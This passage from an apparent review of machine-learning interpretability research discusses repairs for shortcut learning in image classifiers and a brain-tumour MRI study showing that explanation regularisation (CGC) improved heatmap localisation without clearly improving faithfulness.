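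Alavi tested a repair on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, with the background as one shortcut and a watermark as another. The repair retrained the network on copies of the pictures in which a shortcut varied at random. Randomising only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, and randomising only the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and 98.2% with both randomised.

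The losses can be much larger. In an experiment on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, removing four of the shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. On UrbanCars, Alavi tested Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to examples a first network got wrong. It eliminated the loss of accuracy on unusual backgrounds, but accuracy on pictures with only an unusual object fell to 16.4 points below normal. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 20.0% to 71.2%. Someone who reported only worst-group accuracy, or checked only the shortcut they had removed, would miss the damage.

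An editing test can also miss shortcuts when a network uses several. In a network with eight, changing one rarely changed the answer because the others outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the score found all eight. Tests such as pasting a tag onto a picture of a car should therefore record the class score as well as the answer.

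The theory covers only a simple linear classifier, and Alavi used AI tools to develop it and draft the proofs, so it needs independent checking. Its predictions about which groups would lose accuracy mostly held in experiments with deep networks. In those experiments, worst-group accuracy after randomising the background fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edited bird pictures contained the wrong kind of bird but kept the old label. A careless teacher could introduce similar errors into CFKD.

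### Training a network to produce better heatmaps

Other repairs change the explanation during training. The best-known method, "right for the right reasons", penalises high attribution scores on regions that a person has marked as irrelevant, such as the corner with the tag. Researchers then often judge the result by whether the heatmaps highlight the right object.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) argue that the location of a heatmap is the wrong test, because a heatmap can highlight a tumour even when the classifier doesn't depend on those pixels. They call a heatmap faithful if changing the regions it ranks as important changes the classifier's output.

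Their case study used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, with three types of tumour that radiologists had outlined. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and then with Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). This method does not use the outlines. It rewards the network when the heatmap of a flipped or cropped scan matches the flipped or cropped heatmap of the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CGC}}$$

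Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary training error, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CGC}}$ is low when the two heatmaps match, and $\lambda$, set to 0.25, weights the second term. The researchers divided the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn.

| Measure | Better if | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tumour type | higher | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Brightest pixel lies in the tumour | higher | 27.24% | 36.02% |
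| Share of the heatmap in the tumour | higher | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion | higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal | higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last three rows measure faithfulness. Insertion starts from a baseline image, restores the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the class probability rises. Deletion removes those pixels first and measures how quickly it falls. Region removal does something similar with whole patches. CGC placed the heatmaps better, but one faithfulness measure improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

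These measures depend on the network as well as the heatmaps. If CGC taught the network to be confident with less of the picture, the probability would rise sooner during insertion and fall later during deletion, even if the heatmaps were equally faithful. The differences in insertion and deletion scores were also no larger than the variation between the five test groups.

Akter and colleagues' results show that heatmaps can be better placed without being clearly more faithful. They tested one dataset, one kind of network and one random seed, and did not test the original "right for the right reasons" penalty, so their results don't show that such training makes heatmaps less faithful.

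Earlier work had predicted the tumour type in these scans from information outside the tumour, including the choice of slice, which Wallis and Buvat had proposed as a cue. Both networks classified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the heatmap's brightest pixel lay in the tumour in only 7.13% of these scans for the network with ordinary training and 12.67% for the one trained with CGC. Hiding the tumour in the test scans and measuring how much each network's accuracy falls would test more directly whether CGC made the network depend on the tumour.
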